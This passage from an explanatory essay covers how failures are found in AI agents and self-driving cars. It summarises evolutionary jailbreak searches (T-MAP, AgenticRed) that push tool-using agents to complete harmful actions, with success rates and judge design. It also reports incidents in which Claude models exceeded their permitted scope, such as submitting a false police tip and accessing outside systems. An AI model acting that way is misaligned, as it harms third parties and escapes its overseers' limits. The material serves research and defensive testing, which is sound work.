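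Adding a second tool would expose some of these errors, but people also disagree about what is toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and those who had been harassed were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Some users can therefore see a response as a failure while others find it acceptable, and a map based on a single score records only one of those judgements.

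## Tool-using agents: harmful text or completed action

The searches for jailbreaks and toxic prompts mostly tested models that only produce text. Many language models now also work as agents, which can call tools (programs that send a message, run code or change a file) and use the results to choose their next step. An agent can therefore do harm without writing anything that looks harmful, or say it will do something harmful and then fail to do it.

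A company might forbid its office assistant to email the company's pancake recipe to outsiders. If an outsider asks for it anyway, one assistant might report that it has sent the recipe, when it mistyped the address and the message bounced. Another might send the recipe and then apologise, saying that it isn't allowed to share recipes. A judge that read only the final replies would blame the first assistant and clear the second, which leaked the recipe, so the tester has to check what each assistant did.

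### Four outcomes instead of two

*T-MAP* (2026) presents an evolutionary search for prompts that make agents complete harmful actions. It sorts every run into one of four levels:

| Level | Outcome | In the recipe example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refused: the agent calls no tools | It declines |
| 1 | Error: it calls a tool, but the call fails | It lacks permission to open the recipe |
| 2 | Partly completed | It opens the recipe but never sends it |
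| 3 | Fully completed | The outsider receives the recipe |

A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the record of the run and assigns the level. Only level 3 counts as a completed attack, but the search uses all four levels as its score. T-MAP keeps an archive like Rainbow Teaming's, with eight kinds of risk and eight styles of request. A new prompt replaces the one in its cell if its run reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two runs and picks the one that did more harm or got further.

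At levels 1 to 3, the agent was willing to try, which is what HarmBench counts for text. Level 3 is closer to what StrongREJECT measures, which is how much an attacker would gain. Reporting the levels separately helps readers assess both the agent's willingness and the attacker's gain.

The definition still has gaps. Level 0 includes every run without a tool call, so an agent that writes harmful code in its reply but doesn't run it counts as having refused. A tester who also cares about harmful text needs a second oracle to detect it. The levels measure how much of the requested action the agent completed, but not how serious the action was. A completed mild request ranks above a half-completed serious one, so the search might raise its success rate partly by drifting towards milder requests.

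### Refusals and completed harm

The main experiment tested GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in five environments. In these, the agent could run code, use a workplace chat, handle email, control a web browser or manage files. The researchers compared five ways of producing attack prompts. The simplest wrote one prompt for each of the 64 cells. The other four each generated 300 prompts per environment, and the researchers evaluated the best one in each cell. These are the averages over the five environments:

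| Method | Refused | Error or partly completed | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempts | 87.8% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Repeated independent attempts | 63.1% | 26.9% | 10.0% |
| Revising each prompt after its own run | 50.3% | 34.1% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary evolutionary search | 23.1% | 44.4% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP, which also uses the record of actions | 12.5% | 29.7% | 57.8% |

As with Rainbow Teaming, the percentages cover only the prompts left at the end. Part of the improvement over single attempts comes from having more tries, as the second row shows.

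Ordinary evolutionary search got past refusal in 76.9% of cells, but fewer than half of those runs ended in completed harm. T-MAP leads ordinary search by about 11 percentage points if every run without a refusal counts as a success, and by 25 points if only completed harm counts.

The difference is larger within single environments. With ordinary search, the agent refused similar shares of the surviving prompts when it could run code (17.2%) and when it could use email (20.3%). But it completed the harmful action 48.4% of the time with code and only 10.9% with email. In the browser, it attempted 59.4% of the tasks and completed 3.1%, or two out of 64.

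That 3.1% isn't good evidence that the agent was safe in a browser. T-MAP raised it to 37.5% with the same model and tools, so many of the earlier attempts had failed because the prompts led to unworkable plans. An agent may attempt a harmful task and fail only because it executes it badly, and the same task could succeed with a better prompt or a more capable agent.

The researchers also ran each method three times. Across those runs and the five environments, the average rate of completed harm was 22.4% for ordinary search and 54.8% for T-MAP. The main comparison therefore shows a somewhat better than average result for ordinary search. Its results also varied a lot. With files, for example, its completion rate had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with about 1 for T-MAP.

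### More information for the search

T-MAP had more information than ordinary search, so its lead doesn't show how much a better failure definition helps. Before T-MAP rewrote a prompt, a language model analysed what had worked in the parent's run and what had gone wrong in the run T-MAP was trying to beat. T-MAP also kept a running record of which tool calls had succeeded or failed after which other calls. Ordinary search rewrote the parent prompt without analysing these runs.

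To isolate the effect of how failure is defined, a tester would need to run two searches with the same information. One would select prompts that avoid refusal, and the other would select prompts that get the agent to complete the harmful action. The tester would then count the harmful actions completed in each. *T-MAP* doesn't include this comparison. ForgeDAN's experiments changed the score while keeping the rest of the search the same, and the success rate changed greatly, but they tested only text.

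The researchers removed T-MAP's two sources of information one at a time. Without the record of tool calls, refusals rose only from 11.9% to 13.1%, but completed harm fell from 58.4% to 45.7% and errors almost doubled. This is the clearest evidence in the study that refusals and completed actions measure different things, because the change had a large effect on completed harm while barely affecting refusals. Without the analysis of earlier runs, refusals rose to 15.6% and completed harm fell to 49.8%.

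T-MAP's results also depended on the model that wrote the attacks. In the code environment, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Gemma 4 31B cut its completion rate from 56.2% to 18.8%, well below what ordinary search achieved with DeepSeek. The researchers noticed that less capable models wrote worse prompts and that more cautious ones often refused to write attacks. A low rate of completed harm may therefore come from a weak or cautious attacking model.

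Comparing agents' actions is another way to measure the variety of attacks. Prompts in different cells can lead an agent to do the same thing, so a full archive may contain few distinct attacks. T-MAP found an average of 21.8 distinct sequences of tool calls that completed a harmful action, compared with 12.8 for ordinary search. This count doesn't reflect what the agent did with each tool, so an insulting email and a fraudulent one can count as the same sequence. An old attack also counts as new if the agent makes one unnecessary extra call.

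People checked the judge's levels on 96 runs. Of the runs that people considered fully completed, the judge rated about 30% as only partly completed, so it probably understated completed harm. All 96 runs came from T-MAP, so the check doesn't show whether the judge was equally strict with ordinary search.

### AgenticRed under a second judge

An easier way to examine a failure definition is to score an attack method with a judge that wasn't used to develop it. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) does this for a search that evolves the testing system itself, where each candidate is a program that writes and refines attack prompts. In every generation, GPT-5 writes three new programs based on the earlier ones and their scores. The search tries each new program on 16 harmful requests, then tests the best one on 50 and adds it to the archive.

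The name can mislead, because the agent here is the attacker. The model under test only writes text, and HarmBench's classifier decides whether its answer counts as a success. After ten generations, Yuan and colleagues also scored the best programs with StrongREJECT. AutoDAN-Turbo is an earlier attack method:

| Model under test | HarmBench, AgenticRed | HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo | StrongREJECT, AgenticRed | StrongREJECT, AutoDAN-Turbo |
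|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 36% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 62% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 83% | 0.85 | no result |

AgenticRed kept its lead under the second judge, StrongREJECT, which is decent evidence that it hadn't merely learned to exploit HarmBench's classifier. But its scores were no longer nearly perfect. Its results on the three models were within four percentage points of each other under HarmBench, while under StrongREJECT its result on Qwen3 was clearly different from those on the two Llama models.

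An average score of 0.58 could come from 96 answers out of 100 scoring about 0.6 and the rest scoring 0, or from 58 perfect answers and 42 useless ones, so it doesn't show that 42% of the answers were false successes. Human ratings help to distinguish these cases. Five people rated 200 answers, and their majority agreed with 138 of the 151 that the classifier had counted as successes. So most successes were probably real, but many of the answers were vague or weak.

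The same people judged 52 of the 200 answers to be failures, and the classifier had accepted 13 of those. Like ForgeDAN, the evolved programs could stop at the first answer the classifier accepted, so the classifier's mistakes could inflate their success rates. The program evolved against Llama 2 averaged about 324 queries per success on seven newer models.

The programs could contain any code, but in the run against Llama 2 all ten generations used mutation and crossover, so the search kept producing genetic algorithms. Yuan and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 was drawing on published jailbreak research. Both of their judges read only text, so neither can show what these attacks would make an agent do.

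### Keeping the harm inside the test

A successful jailbreak test leaves harmful text in a log, but when an agent test reaches level 3, the agent has already sent the message or changed the file. Testers therefore need a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect anyone outside. The T-MAP experiments used one. A sandbox is especially important for evolutionary search, which runs hundreds of prompts and breeds new ones from those that do the most harm. If a prompt led the agent to damage a real website, the search would store that prompt and generate more like it.

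Several incidents in 2026 show what can happen without reliable containment, though they occurred in evaluations that did not use evolutionary search. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

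Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), in July it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, among other things, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions can have gaps, just as an oracle can. Submitting the same false tip on a sandboxed copy of the website would have revealed the gap without involving the police.

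*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Until recently, some testers deliberately allowed such access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests.

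Testers can also believe a sandbox is closed when it isn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the company found the fourth incident later. Testers should therefore check the connection before a search begins, because reading the records afterwards may miss incidents and can't undo the harm.

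Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks such an action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This second barrier is useful, but it can stop only behaviour that the classifier recognises.

The design of a sandbox also affects how many failures a search finds. If a simulated email system accepts every address, some attempts that would fail in reality count as completed. If the simulation contains no outsiders to write to, even an agent that complies with the request can't get past level 2 in the recipe example. *T-MAP* acknowledges that real systems often add permission checks and ask users to confirm an action, which could prevent some of the attacks that succeeded in its sandbox. To estimate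 the risk of a particular product, a developer would need to reproduce those safeguards in the sandbox.

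## What a count of found failures says about safety

Success rates such as T-MAP's 57.8% are measured on tests that a search selected because they were dangerous, so a developer can't infer from them how often the same agent would do harm in ordinary use. Failure counts from driving simulators have the same limitation.

Suppose a self-driving system fails once in a million ordinary trips, and an evolutionary search finds 50 failures in 500 tests. The failure rate in the tests is 10%, or 100,000 times the rate in use. Both rates can be correct. The system might fail only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at dusk, which happens once in 100,000 trips, and even then only a tenth of the time. Once the search generates only this situation, the system will fail in a tenth of the tests.

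Another system could produce the same test results and be far more dangerous:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the situation arises | 1 in 100,000 trips | 1 in 100 trips |
| How often the system then fails | 10% | 10% |
| Result of the evolved tests | 50 failures in 500 | 50 failures in 500 |
| Failure rate in use | 1 in 1,000,000 trips | 1 in 1,000 trips |

The first row has to come from records of real traffic, because the search provides no information about it. In principle, a tester could correct for this by weighting each test by how often it arises in use, divided by how often the search generates it. But the chance that an evolutionary search generates a particular test depends on the scores of all the earlier tests, so it's very hard to calculate. The search is still the quicker way to find failures, since system A would need about 50 million ordinary trips to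 produce 50 failures.

The count can also mislead a developer who only wants to know which of two systems is safer. Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tested two prototype emergency braking systems. They took their scenarios from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. For each system, they ran ten sets of 978 random tests and ten sets of about 1,000 evolved tests, with a score that favoured a short time to collision. Pooling the ten sets gives these shares of tests that ended in a collision:

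| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Evolved tests | 19.9% | 42.1% |

The two systems did about equally well in random tests, but the search made the second look twice as bad. With the same search settings, one set of tests on the second system had a failure rate of 11% and another had a rate of 71%. A developer who ran one set for each system could have ranked either one as worse.

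Even the 4.0% rate doesn't apply to real roads, because the random tests drew their values from a list designed to reproduce common accident situations, which don't occur on most drives.

### When a search finds nothing

Hauer and colleagues would consider a car safe if it kept a safe distance even in the worst scenario, but a search finds only the worst scenario it ran. If the lowest remaining buffer in 500 tests is +3 metres, an untested scenario might still have a buffer of −5 metres. The lowest tested value can never be below the true minimum, so any error makes the car look safer than it is. Hauer and colleagues also propose comparing systems by their worst cases, which would favour a system whose worst case is harder to find.

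Failures can occur in a narrow range of conditions. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) describes a car that follows another vehicle through a right turn while a pedestrian crosses. When the vehicle ahead drives at 3 m/s, it hides the pedestrian for too long and the car hits them. When it drives at 4 m/s, the car sees the pedestrian earlier and brakes in time. At 2 m/s, the car sees the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop. A search that tried only 2 and 4 m/s would have missed the collision.

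A search can also find nothing because of its own rules. Zhong and colleagues' tool, AutoFuzz, accepts a new scenario only if it differs enough from the violations already found. As they tightened this rule, the number of violations found in 300 simulations fell from 175 to 35, and then to 0. The count reached 0 because the tool could no longer generate any scenario different enough to run, not because the car had become safer.

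### The rule of three

For random tests, there is a standard way to draw a conclusion from a run without failures. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. If the true failure rate were higher, 500 passes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. A bound of 0.6% is weak assurance for a car, since it allows a failure in about one trip in 170. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trips would take about three million trips without a failure.

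The rule of three requires independent tests that represent ordinary use, and evolved tests meet neither condition. Suppose 2% of all possible scenarios cause a failure. The chance that 500 independent random tests would miss all of them is about 1 in 24,000. But an evolutionary search might start with only 20 random tests, which would miss the failures 67% of the time. If the best-scoring tests were far from the failures, the other 480 could be variations on harmless near misses. If none of the 500 tests failed, the rule would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, less than a third of the actual 2%.

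Even with random tests, the bound applies only to the mix of scenarios the tests came from. In Klück and colleagues' 9,780 random tests of the second braking system, the front of the car never hit the pedestrian who crossed from the left. The rule of three puts the rate of such collisions below about 0.03%. In another set, which combined the same listed values systematically, 1.3% of tests ended in this kind of collision. The two results are compatible because the systematic tests used some combinations of values more often. A manufacturer that quoted the 0.03% would therefore have to show that real traffic resembles the random mix.

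A search that tries to cause failures and finds none may be better evidence of safety than the same number of random tests that find none. How much better depends on how often the search finds a failure when one exists. On the transmission's speed limit, for example, the evolutionary tool ForeSee missed a known violation in two trials out of ten, while random search missed it in all ten. A tester can estimate this miss rate for a new system by planting faults in the software and counting how many the search misses. The estimate is useful only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to check.

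### Estimating what lies between the tests

Some search methods calculate a confidence level themselves. *Falsification of cyber-physical systems with robustness uncertainty quantification through stochastic optimization* (Mathesen, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that models how the robustness value depends on the inputs, both across the whole range and within smaller regions. If the search finds no violation, it uses the results to quantify the confidence that none exists.

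Any such calculation needs an assumption about how sharply the score can change between two tests. Suppose a car keeps a buffer of 12 metres at both 100 and 110 km/h. If a change of 1 km/h can alter the buffer by at most 2 metres, the buffer is at least 12 − 10 = 2 metres at 105 km/h, the speed farthest from both tests, so the tester can rule out a violation anywhere between them. If a change of 1 km/h can alter the buffer by up to 3 metres, the buffer at 105 km/h could be as low as −3 metres, and the tester needs another test. A statistical model usually estimates this sensitivity from the tests and attaches a probability to the result.

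The estimate can be badly wrong if behaviour changes abruptly. In Zhong and colleagues' example, a model fitted to the passes at 2 and 4 m/s might give a low probability of failure at 3 m/s. Part-X made a more obvious error on the transmission benchmark. For one rule, it put the upper limit on the share of failing inputs at zero, despite finding violations in every trial. A confidence level from such a method is only as reliable as the method's model, so testers should check the method on systems with known failures.

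### Testing combinations

Combinatorial testing replaces the search with a coverage guarantee. The tester lists a few values for each variable, and a program builds a set of tests in which every pair of values from different variables appears at least once. For ten variables with ten values each, covering all the pairs takes at least 100 tests and covering all the triples takes at least 1,000, compared with ten billion for testing every possible combination.

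If every test passes, the tester knows that no two listed values are enough on their own to cause a failure. Failures could still come from combinations of three or more values, or from values missing from the list. According to Klück and colleagues, studies of ordinary software such as servers and databases found that combinations of four to six values were enough to reveal all faults. Nobody yet knows how many are enough for driving.

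Klück and colleagues compared this method with search and random testing on the two braking systems. They distinguished five types of collision: hitting the car ahead, and hitting either of two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car. These are the numbers of types found, with the range over ten sets for the methods that involve chance:

| Method | Tests per set | Types found, first system | Types found, second system |
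|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| Evolutionary search | about 1,000 | 2–5 | 3–4 |
| All pairs | 978 | 4 | 5 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 5 | 5 |

The search found several times as many failures as random testing but hardly any more types of failure. On the first system, it concentrated on the pedestrian coming from the right, whom parked cars often hide, and so generated fewer collisions with the pedestrian coming from the left. The evolved tests also covered fewer pairs of values than random tests, about 75% compared with 80%.

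The complete result for triples is less impressive because that set had more than twice as many tests as all ten search sets combined. The comparison with pairs is fairer. On the second system, about 1,000 tests found a type of collision that all ten search sets missed. But only one of those tests revealed it, so a slightly different set of pairs might have missed it too.

Klück and colleagues recommend using search to find failures quickly during development, and suggest that combinatorial testing may suit the final assessment. They write that if a search finds no failure, "the result is unspecified". This view is stricter than Hauer and colleagues' and fits the evidence better.

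### Retraining on the failures

Developers can use a list of failures to make a system safer even if the list can't measure how safe the system is. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a neural network that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator. For each of four traffic situations, they took 200 collisions that AutoFuzz had found, used 100 for retraining and kept the other 100 for testing.

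The network needed examples of correct driving, so they had a rule-based controller drive the first 100 scenarios. This controller knows the exact position of every road user. They kept the camera images from the runs it completed successfully, about 2,000 images in all, and trained the network on them once. The retrained network then drove the other 100 scenarios:

| Situation | Successful runs used for retraining | Failures fixed, out of 100 |
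|---|---|---|
| Turning right behind a slowing car | 64 | 82 |
| Turning left at a junction without signals | 47 | 76 |
| Crossing a junction without signals | 91 | 100 |
| Changing lane | 64 | 75 |

This is encouraging for so little training, but Zhong and colleagues rightly call the study preliminary. They didn't rerun the original network on the 100 test scenarios for comparison. The same test in CARLA can give different results from run to run, so some of these failures might have disappeared without retraining. The test scenarios also came from the same search as the training scenarios. When Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, old attacks almost stopped working, but a new search still succeeded in 39% of cells. A new AutoFuzz search against the retrained network would have been a harder test, as would a check that the network still drove well in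 other situations.

### Evidence from the road

Estimating how often a car fails in use requires observing it in use. Klück and colleagues described driving hundreds of millions of test kilometres without an accident as practically infeasible and dangerous. Waymo has since driven a similar distance, mostly by carrying passengers in its driverless taxis in several US cities, though it has had some accidents.

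Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The human figure for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

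The analysis counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Counting this way in DoppelTest's random baseline would have given 1,109 failures, none of which the researchers blamed on Apollo. Ignoring fault is less of a problem here because the figures for human drivers also include crashes that the other driver caused.

In three of the cities, Waymo's figures show no crashes with serious or fatal injuries at all, so the rule of three gives an upper bound for each. The rates are per million miles:

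| City | Miles driven | Upper bound for Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record of zero serious crashes in Los Angeles is strong evidence that its cars are in fewer of them there than human drivers are. Its cars also had zero in Atlanta, but they have driven so much less there that their true rate could still be higher than the human one. Waymo doesn't report a separate result for fatal crashes because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for one.

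A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also provides independent support. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but Waymo regularly updates its software and combines the miles from different versions. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who warns that today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Separating the versions would help, but each estimate would then be based on fewer miles and have a wider margin of error.

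Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways.

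Waymo's crash analysis covers only surface streets, so it wouldn't include these incidents even if one had ended in a collision. A simulator whose oracle checked only for collisions would have passed all four cars. To find this failure, a tester would need scenarios with closed lanes and an oracle that counts entering one as a failure. Waymo had already paused freeway rides and made changes after similar incidents in May. A tester would therefore also need to vary the closures enough to check that a fix works beyond the cases that prompted it.
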